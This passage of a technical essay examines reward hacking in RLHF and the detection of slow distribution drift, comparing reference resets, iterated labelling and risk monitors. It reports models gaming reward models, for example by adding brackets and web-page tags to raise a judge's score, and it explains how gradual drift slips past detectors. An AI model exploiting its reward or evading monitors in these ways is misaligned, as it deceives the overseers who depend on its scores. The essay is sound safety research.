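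The formula also implies a general condition. Let $d$ be the amount by which the reward model overstates the intended reward $r^*$. As $\beta$ falls and the model moves further from its reference, the average overstatement rises whenever

$$\text{Var}(d) + \text{Cov}(d, r^*) > 0.$$

The first term is positive if some answers are more overrated than others. The second term can cancel it only if the overrated answers are mostly bad. For instance, a reward model that gives every answer half its proper score overrates the bad answers (those with negative scores) and underrates the good ones, but still ranks them correctly. Training then lowers the average overrating. In most other cases, including when errors are unrelated to quality, training raises it.

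Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the penalty helps with a reliable reward and with an unreliable one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small language models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answers. In others, another small language model judged them with access to the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

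| Reward and model size | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the judge and no penalty, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The smaller model learned to add brackets and web-page tags that raised the judge's score without making the answers right. With the rule, the penalty did not help, and the smaller model did eight points worse with it. So a fixed reference can block real improvement, and how much it protects depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward.

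The quality of the reference matters too. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, a 2026 paper on image generators, describes the same tradeoff. A fixed reference keeps the generator out of regions where the reward model is weak, but anchoring too strongly to a poor one pulls it back towards low-quality images.

### Replacing the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed updating the reference as the model learns. They applied this to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. Their version, TR-DPO, updates the reference in one of two ways. A *hard update* copies the current model into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A *soft update* moves the reference's parameters a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the current model's at every step.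 The soft update is an exponentially weighted average, like those in adaptive detectors, but it averages a model's parameters instead of sensor readings.

Their reason was that ordinary DPO often makes the preferred texts less likely as well as the rejected ones, so probability moves to texts unlike any in the data. They suspect that training then has trouble reversing that shift because the loss surface has become too flat, and that a new reference restores its curvature.

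The gains were often large when GPT-4 was the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, hard updates raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 18.2 to 27.7 percent. In some settings, the method did worse than ordinary DPO. In a dialogue task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the soft version won 35.0 percent of comparisons and lost 40.6 percent. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that, compared with ordinary DPO, models with a moving reference reached their best quality further from the original model and had higher quality at the same large divergence.

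This is good evidence that distance from the original is not harmful in itself, although the researchers acknowledge doubts about using GPT-4 as the only judge. But TR-DPO updated only the reference model. The human preferences in the training data stayed fixed, and the model could not add its own recent texts to the preferred ones. A detector that re-fits to an agent's recent behaviour has no such fixed set of judgements.

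In 2025, NVIDIA researchers added resets to long reinforcement learning runs with a method called ProRL. According to Ackermann and colleagues, they did so because the penalty eventually outweighed the reward. In *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report on prolonged training, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) give the same reason and add that a static reference penalises useful changes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, with rewards that programs could check. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser.

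The training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. Extending the first run led to a sharp drop in performance on coding problems, and a reset restored progress. By the end, the reported gains were 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent in logic puzzles. These gains can't all be attributed to the resets, because the researchers also changed the data, the rewards and other settings between runs. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, as the original model had often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

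The one sign that the model had found a gap in the reward came in the third run, when its answers suddenly got much longer, mainly because it repeated them and failed to stop. The NVIDIA team doesn't blame the resets for this, and the run had also introduced new kinds of task. In the next two runs, the team added a penalty for answers that didn't end properly. They caught the problem because they were monitoring answer length and validation scores, neither of which depended on the reference model.

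### Fifty small shifts in one direction

The effect of repeated resets is easy to calculate for a policy that chooses a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the mean by $\delta$, the divergence is

$$KL = \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a shift of 0.2. Suppose the engineers then make the new policy the reference, and repeat. After 50 resets, with every shift in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 and the divergence from the original policy is $10^2/2 = 50$. The engineers still measure 0.02 in each round, because they measure from that round's reference, and all 50 measurements add up to only 1. If each shift had gone up or down at random, the expected divergence from the original would also have been 1. The other 49 come from the shifts all going in the same direction, which an error in the reward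 can cause.

Whether such drift does harm depends on the reward. Suppose the designed reward rises by 1 for each unit of shift and $\beta$ is 5, so the best shift in every round is 0.2. Suppose also that the intended reward changes by $m - m^2/2$ when the mean has moved by $m$, so it is highest at $m = 1$.

| Rounds | Total shift | Meter reading | Divergence from the original | Change in designed reward | Change in intended reward |
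|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.02 | 50 | 10 | −40 |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay in the first row and miss nearly two thirds of the possible improvement. With resets, it achieves all of the improvement after five rounds but loses it after another five. Neither the designed reward nor the meter readings indicate that the fifth round is the time to stop.

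The robot's detector can miss this kind of drift too. Suppose the robot starts by taking the crowded street on 5 percent of its journeys. Each month's training penalises divergence from the previous month's policy and raises the odds of choosing that street by 10.5 percent. After three years, the robot takes it on 66 percent of journeys, but the share never rises by more than about 2.5 points in a month. With 1,000 sampled journeys a month, that is about 1.1 standard errors, so a detector that compares neighbouring months would probably miss the change. If training had always penalised divergence from the original policy instead, the share would have stayed at about 5.5 percent.

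Ackermann and colleagues derive a general version of this. If each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds with resets at penalty strength $\beta$ end with the same policy as one round at $\beta/k$, so resets would only weaken the penalty gradually. In their experiments, however, resets did better than a weaker penalty. One task was summarising Reddit posts, with a large *gold* reward model used in place of people. Both approaches scored similarly on the ordinary reward model, but resets scored significantly higher on the gold model.

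The next table gives the percentage of comparisons against reference answers that each model won, with a fixed reference and with resets. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers to instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
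| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

They reset every 200 steps and attribute the gains on summaries to what happens late in each round. The reward rose quickly and levelled off, and training then settled where small changes to the model made little difference to the reward. The reward model was more accurate there. They theorize that a narrow peak in the reward model's scores is probably an error, because two nearly identical answers should deserve nearly the same reward. But they warn that the reward can also be wrong across a broad region.

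The results for instructions are less encouraging. Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training new reward models each time. Resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model. That fits the calculation above, in which moving further helps only while the reward remains accurate.

### Fresh labels

Unlike these resets, *Iterated RLHF* adds new human judgements. In each round, people compare answers from the current model, the reward model retrains on their choices, and the language model trains again. The designed reward can then improve as the model's behaviour changes, which is the best reply to the worry about a moving reference.

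In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four such rounds, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and a reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. The language model then trained for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

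Fresh labels reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, versions that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

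Two design choices made a large difference. Reward models that learned from the labels of all rounds did better than those that learned only from the latest. Restarting the language model from the original each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, and measured the penalty from there, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same way of combining labels, models that restarted from the original improved every time.

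Continuing from the last model is close to a reference reset, so this result is evidence against resets even when fresh labels are available. However, it comes from small models and a very weak penalty, and part of the problem was that the model's answers had lost their variety. Restarting also limits how far the model can build on earlier progress. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest model led to steady improvement, but could not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

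Fresh labels can also take several rounds to work. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes training that amplifies an unwanted bias in a model's answers. In each new round, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the rankings to the earlier data. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed it but also reduced the gain in answer quality.

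Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining a reward model on the policy's own output can even reinforce the errors the policy exploits. The policy's output determines which examples the reward model learns from next, but ordinary training does not account for this influence. In one simulation, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space for a single best point. The reward model, a small neural network, was retrained in each of 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent examples, five of them new and all correctly labelled. The policy first moved towards the best point, then drifted away from it. This drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network helped considerably.

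Their remedy compares the reward model's scores for the same answer before and after an update. If the score has fallen, the reward model had probably been overrating that answer, so the method makes the language model less likely to choose it. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model, using another model's preferences as labels. On 817 test questions, the new method won 242 comparisons with ordinary iterated RLHF, lost 201 and tied the rest. A version that could also use the labelling model when choosing answers won 440 and lost 256.

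A novelty detector that re-fits to the robot's journeys has less protection than any of these methods, because nobody labels the journeys before they enter the reference. If people judged some of the journeys, the comparison that Gauthier and colleagues use could also serve as a warning. When retraining on those judgements keeps lowering the scores of whatever the robot has recently learned to prefer, the robot is probably exploiting an error in the reward.

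## Ways to adapt without losing sight of slow shifts

Re-fitting replaces the detector's record of the conditions in which people tested the reward, but engineers can keep a copy, since a few thousand readings from June take up very little storage. The delivery robot can then run one detector against the June data and another against recent data.

### Two references

The two detectors can agree or disagree in four ways.

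| Fixed reference | Re-fitted reference | Likely meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | The street resembles both June and last month | Carry on |
| Silent | Alarm | Conditions have changed suddenly but remain within the tested range, as when the snow melts | Carry on, but check the sensors |
| Alarm | Alarm | Conditions have suddenly become unlike anything tested | Slow down, stop or call for help |
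| Alarm | Silent | The street has left the tested conditions, either slowly or some time ago | Ask people to review how the robot behaves |

Silence from both is weaker evidence than it seems, because both detectors measure the same features and miss changes in anything else.

The last row concerns slow drift. In the earlier example, where the level rises by 0.005 standard deviations per step, the re-fitted detector raised almost no alarms, while the fixed one raised more and more.

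Engineers can also measure the distance between the two references, which is the amount of change that re-fitting has absorbed. A running average is much less noisy than a single reading. With the example's update rate of 0.01, its typical error is about 0.07 standard deviations. The drift produces a distance of 1 standard deviation after about 300 steps, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

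The method takes little compute, but it can require a lot of human attention. In an open world, the fixed detector may never stop raising alerts once it starts, and the robot would then request human review continually.

### A delayed reference

One compromise is to let the reference adapt, but with a delay. Wang, Kruger and Irwin (2005) did this for chemical processes in *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*. Their monitor re-fits a principal component model on a sliding window, but tests each new reading against the model from $N$ steps earlier. They found that this delay made slowly developing drifts easier to detect.

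For a weighted average with update rate $\lambda$ and a steady drift of $b$ per step, the usual gap is $b/\lambda$. During a delay of $N$ steps the world moves a further $bN$, so the gap becomes

$$\frac{b}{\lambda} + bN.$$

With $b = 0.005$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $N = 500$, the gap is 3 standard deviations instead of 0.5, and half of the readings set off the alarm.

The delay also brings back some false alarms. In the earlier example of wandering camera brightness, a delay of 500 steps would raise the re-fitted detector's false alarm rate from 0.34 percent to about 4.8 percent. The rate would then stay at that level, whereas with a fixed reference it keeps rising. A harmless sudden change would also keep the alarm on for at least 500 steps, until the delayed reference began to include it.

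A delay only changes which speeds of drift the detector can detect. If the drift is ten times slower, the gap falls to 0.3 and the detector absorbs the change much as before. Detecting a change that takes years requires a delay of months or years.

With a delay of exactly one year, the delivery robot's detector compares each November with the previous one, so the effects of dusk and wet leaves largely cancel, much as daily and weekly patterns did for the water engineers. If crowding rises by three standard deviations over three years, the yearly gap is one standard deviation, which makes alarms about eight times as frequent, whereas the one-month gap made hardly any difference. But this reference is not available for the first year, and if crowding kept rising at the same rate for ten years, the gap would still be only one standard deviation. The delayed detector can therefore show that the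 street is changing, but only a comparison with the June data can show how far it has moved from the tested conditions.

### Updating only with confirmed data

Engineers can also update the reference only with data that a person or system has confirmed as normal. Often that system is the detector itself, as in Garrido and colleagues' monitor for the cable-driven platform.

Such a gate blocks sudden changes but lets slow ones through. Suppose it admits every reading within three standard deviations of the current reference. After a sudden jump of five standard deviations, it rejects about 98 percent of readings, but the detector would have caught that jump anyway. With the slow drift above, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations, and the gate admits more than 99 percent of readings. It therefore gives almost no protection against absorption, and it can keep the alarm on for a long time after a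 harmless jump.

A person can do better, depending on what they check. An engineer who confirms that the cameras work and that this month looks like last month will approve every step of a slow change. A reviewer who watches sampled scenes and judges whether the robot behaved well is comparing its behaviour with what people want, and that standard doesn't change with the data. This reviewer could notice people stepping into the road even if it had grown more common over three years.

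A sample can miss rare dangers, and the reviewer's own standards may also drift. Someone who sees a slightly worse street every month may come to accept behaviour that would have shocked them in the first June. Mixing some old scenes into each month's sample, without telling the reviewer which they are, would help reveal this drift.

A gate also needs a rule for handling rejected scenes. If engineers leave them out of the reference, the detector keeps raising alarms about them. Those alarms are correct until someone fixes the reward, but engineers may be tempted to treat them as a fault in the detector.

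### Resetting to the start

Periodic resets are a cruder remedy. The best evidence on them comes from *test-time adaptation*, in which a classifier keeps adjusting its weights to unlabelled data after deployment. A common method, Tent, adjusts the weights to make the classifier more confident. This often helps at first, but there are no labels to correct the classifier's errors, which can build up until it assigns nearly every image to the same few classes.

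*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a long test of adaptation to gradual change, called Continuously Changing Corruptions. It applies two kinds of image damage at once, such as blur and noise, and gradually increases one while reducing the other. Each run has 7.5 million images. The test has three levels of difficulty and three speeds, and the difficulty stays constant within a run so that changes in accuracy reflect the adaptation.

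Their own method, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, and otherwise adapts like an existing method called ETA. The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly, averaged over the speeds.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
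| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Resets work here because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On separate test data, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so each reset did little harm. Increasing the reset interval from 1,000 to 2,000 steps barely changed accuracy on a tuning set, from 46.7 to 46.4 percent.

ETA's results also show that gates can fail. ETA learns only from images that it classifies confidently and for which its prediction differs enough from its average past prediction. This filter did not prevent the collapse on the medium and hard runs, presumably because a failing classifier can be confident about its mistakes.

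Later work accepts the value of resets but criticises the fixed schedule. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset only when the predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They restore the layers nearest the output first, and more layers when the problem looks worse. Added to ROID, a strong adaptive method, their scheme reached 22.2 percent accuracy on the hard runs, compared with 15.4 percent for fixed resets and 12.5 percent for ROID alone. When they made each kind of damage last for an irregular length of time, fixed resets did slightly worse than no resets, at 16.0 against 16.5 percent.

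Their trigger causes a reset whenever the current value exceeds its moving average, however slightly. Even a slow rise therefore causes a reset, although the average rises too. Noise can also cause resets. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did no harm and even improved accuracy. A novelty detector could not use a rule this sensitive, because each unnecessary alarm takes up somebody's time.

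If engineers reset a novelty detector to its June reference, it briefly compares the street with the tested conditions again. Suppose conditions on the street have shifted by three standard deviations since June and the reference then adapts at a rate of 0.01. The reset would cause about 18 extra alarms, most of them in the first 70 steps, and then the alarms would stop. An engineer who mistook them for a settling-in problem would miss the only sign of the change. A detector that continuously compares the street with the June data gives the same information without the interruption, so resets are more useful for repairing a model than for noticing drift.

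### Tracking harm when people supply labels

All these remedies still measure novelty, and most novelty is harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, instead measures how badly a model is doing. A model's *risk* is its expected loss, such as the share of images it misclassifies. Before deployment, the engineers estimate the risk on labelled data and calculate an upper limit $\hat U$ for it. After deployment, they average the loss over all labelled cases so far and calculate a lower limit $\hat L_t$ for the average risk up to time $t$. The monitor raises an alarm when

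$$\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rise in risk that they are willing to tolerate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously. Ordinary limits hold only for one check at a chosen time, so someone who checks after every case will eventually see a false alarm by chance. With the simultaneous limits, if the engineers choose a 5 percent error rate, the monitor has at most a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with known upper and lower bounds. It allows the distribution to drift if the engineers use a suitable formula for the limit.

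In one simulation, the share of one class rose in steps from 25 to 85 percent, and the monitor consistently detected the harm. On handwritten digits, several kinds of image damage did not harm the classifier's performance, but shifting the digits sideways consistently did, though it would hardly bother a person. A detector that scored how strange the images looked might have ranked these changes differently.

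A fixed limit such as $\hat U$ can't adapt to the harm, but the average compared with it responds slowly, especially after a long stable period, even though such a period helps a detector with a growing reference. In the 300-day example, the designed reward's expected error rises by 0.002 a day. If a stable year comes first and the tolerance is 0.1, the average doesn't pass the tolerance until about 248 days into the drift, even with perfect measurements. By then the true rise is almost 0.5.

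One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This removes the dilution but weakens the guarantee, which now limits only how often false alarms occur on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related method and finds that, on average, it detects more harmful changes sooner. That is sensible for a single change, but on a slow ramp it means the monitor reacts slowly while the harm is small and faster as it grows.

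For the delivery robot, people's judgements of sampled scenes could serve as labels even if they arrived weeks late, but the sample would have to be representative. Complaints alone would give a biased sample, since people complain mostly about bad scenes.

Bounding the loss is also harder than it looks. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 600 judgements to put a one-sided 95 percent limit within 0.05 of the average. If a collision with a blind pedestrian counts as 100, getting within 0.5 takes about 60,000 judgements. Formulas that use the observed variance, which Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer, could reduce this to a few thousand when such scenes are rare. Capping every loss at 1 would also reduce the number of judgements needed, but it would count the collision as no worse than a minor nuisance. The partly automatic labelling that Zhang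 and colleagues propose keeps a similar limit on false alarms.

### Tracking harm without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with another model that estimates the main model's errors.

1. Train the error estimator on labelled data from before deployment.
2. Choose a cut-off for the estimated error so that most cases above it really do have large errors.
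3. After deployment, track the share of cases above the cut-off.
4. Raise an alarm when that share is high enough to imply that large errors have become more common.

The estimator only has to rank cases roughly. In tests on four datasets, its estimates explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors, yet the monitor detected 83 percent of the harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. In the most realistic test, which used US census data from different states and years, the cut-off method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts and the simpler version detected 1 percent.

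The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases with a high estimated error but a low true error do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim this always holds, but they found only small violations in realistic data.

The assumption does not prevent misses. If the estimator never learned that crowded pavements are a problem, it gives them low scores, and the monitor raises no alarm while the harm grows, even though the assumption holds perfectly. The robot's designers would face this problem because hurrying was almost always acceptable in the June scenes. The estimator would need examples of the reward going wrong, and if the designers had many of those, they would probably have corrected the reward.

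*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to classifiers that keep adapting. It replaces the separate error estimator with the classifier's own uncertainty. Adaptation can change how uncertain the classifier is in general, so the method chooses a new cut-off after each update, using the same labelled data from before deployment. The permitted risk stays fixed throughout.

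One of their tests gradually increased the noise in a stream of images. With Tent adaptation, the risk still passed its limit, but later. The monitor without labels raised its alarm soon after an equivalent monitor with labels. In the same test, Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed for ordinary classification error, and their limit became too loose to be useful. On satellite images from later years, the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by making Tent adapt too fast.

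Schirmer and colleagues note that checking their assumption requires labels from after deployment, which the method is meant to do without. The method also relies on the classifier being less certain when it is wrong. The delivery robot might show no such uncertainty about hurrying through a gap, because its designed reward is clear in that case.

### Shifts that a monitor can adapt to

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to separate changes that a monitor can adapt to from those it can't. Their method runs two monitors side by side. The main monitor tracks how far the model's predictions are from the true labels, while the other tracks only the inputs, such as a patient's age.

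Each monitor works like a gambler betting that something has changed. It ranks each new case by how extreme its score is compared with a set of earlier cases, called the calibration set. If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so no betting strategy wins on average. A gambler who starts with 1 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. Engineers who accept a 1 percent chance of ever having a false alarm can set the monitor to raise an alarm at 100.

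When the input monitor detects a change, the main monitor starts reweighting the calibration set. If older patients have become twice as common, each older patient in the set counts twice as much. The main monitor then tests whether the prediction errors match those expected from the reweighted set. An alarm from the input monitor alone suggests that the method has adapted to the change. Alarms from both monitors suggest that the inputs have shifted too far for it to adapt. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

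The 1 percent guarantee holds only if that relationship is constant and the weights are correct. A later version of the paper added a condition to the general theory that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. This condition holds automatically in the paper's experiments. Prinster and colleagues noticed that it was missing when they used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to review their proofs.

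On medical spending data, a standard monitor raised an alarm about a harmless change in the inputs, while the reweighted monitor adapted and did not. When the relationship between inputs and labels changed, the reweighted monitor raised an alarm after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. It was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets. The advantage was smaller when both methods used versions designed to find a change partway through the data. These versions took 102 and 111 cases on the medical data, and they tied on bicycle hire data. All of these changes were abrupt, so the figures don't show how long it would take to detect a slow one.

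New cases join the calibration set until the input monitor raises its alarm, so slow drift could enter the set before reweighting starts. The set then stays fixed, and as the drift grows, the monitor has to rely on fewer of its cases. If one normally distributed feature has shifted by $d$ standard deviations, a reweighted set of $n$ cases carries about as much information as $n e^{-d^2}$ equally weighted ones. For a set of 1,000, this is 368 after a shift of one standard deviation and 18 after a shift of two. After a shift of three, a single case may dominate. Engineers could track this equivalent number of cases and raise an alarm when it gets too low. It would measure how far the inputs have drifted from the calibration set, and re-fitting couldn't reset it.

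An adaptation that succeeds may still leave the robot behaving badly. Suppose the June data included a few crowded scenes in which people judged the designed reward to be badly wrong. As crowding increased, the reweighting would give these scenes more weight, large errors would become the expected result, and the main monitor would not raise an alarm. This is reasonable for a model that predicts medical spending, since it can report a wider range for each prediction, but a robot acts on its reward, so the larger error is itself harmful. WATCH would therefore need a monitor of average loss beside it, and both would need people's judgements as labels. Without those labels, only the input monitor, which is a novelty detector, still works.

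### Testing detectors with ramps

To choose among these remedies, engineers need tests in which the same change happens at different speeds. SAIL-ON's trials can't provide this because each has a single switch. Press and colleagues' runs are a useful model because they vary the speed, although their main results average across speeds. The runs also show that a test has to be long, since ETA showed no sign of collapse on an older benchmark a tenth as long.

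A suitable test would use a simulated world with a hidden score for the intended reward, like those Çağatan and Zhao used. The evaluators would choose a starting point and an end point, then run the change between them as a jump and as ramps of several lengths. They would pair each harmful ramp with a harmless one of the same size and speed, and with a control run of the same length in which nothing changes.

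The controls are essential on long ramps. A detector that raises false alarms on 0.27 percent of readings will raise about 270 of them over 100,000 readings, so counting the first alarm as a detection would make every detector look perfect. Evaluators should count only the alarms beyond the number raised in the control run.

The next table shows possible results of such a test for one feature that rises by five standard deviations. It gives the chance that a reading at the end of the ramp sets off the alarm, with an update rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 3, ignoring noise in the reference. The last column gives the total intended reward lost by the time the level reaches 3, where half of the readings set off the fixed detector. It assumes that the robot loses 0.01 of intended reward per step for each standard deviation of change.

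| Length of ramp in steps | Re-fitted | Re-fitted, 500 steps behind | Fixed | Intended reward lost by level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 50% | 98% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 98% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 98% | 900 |

An average over all four speeds would hide the speed at which the re-fitted detectors stop working, which is the most important fact about them. Slow ramps cause considerable loss even for a detector that never adapts (last column), because the robot spends longer in slightly bad conditions before the alarm. A report should therefore give both the share of ramps detected and the loss before the alarm for each speed.

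The harmless ramps would measure the drawback of the fixed reference, which can't distinguish a harmless rise of five standard deviations from a harmful one. Some ramps should also pause or reverse, since Lim and colleagues' results with irregular timing suggest that a method can fit a regular schedule too closely.

### Alarms that never stop

In an open world, a fixed reference that covers everything the robot records will raise alarms forever, which is the main objection to using one. Engineers can instead let the detector re-fit freely to brightness and scenery, and keep fixed references only for features that bear on the reward. For the delivery robot, these might be how close it passes to people, how fast it is going when it does, and how often someone changes course to avoid it. If the three features were independent and stable, a threshold of three standard deviations would give false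 alarms on about 0.8 percent of readings, and averaging over a day would allow a much lower rate.

These features may also drift permanently. When they do, the alarm should lead to a decision by people, who can retest the reward on the current street, revise it if necessary, and then add the newly tested conditions to the fixed reference. The reference would change only after people had checked the reward, so it would remain a record of tested conditions. This takes more work than monthly re-fitting, because somebody has to watch the robot and judge its behavior.

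Designers must still choose which features to monitor, and those who overlooked people stepping into the road when they wrote the reward could overlook them again. But naming a feature is easier than deciding how large its penalty should be. A designer who can't set the penalty for a near miss can still guess that distance from pedestrians matters. Listing too many features is also safer than adding too many penalties, since an unnecessary feature causes some false alarms, while an unnecessary penalty changes how the robot behaves.

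The people on the pavement may know better than the designers which features belong on the list. Residents of the home for elderly people would probably think of including the robot's speed behind someone with a walking frame before an engineer did. Statistics can't determine whether the designers, the robot's owner or the people it passes should choose the features.
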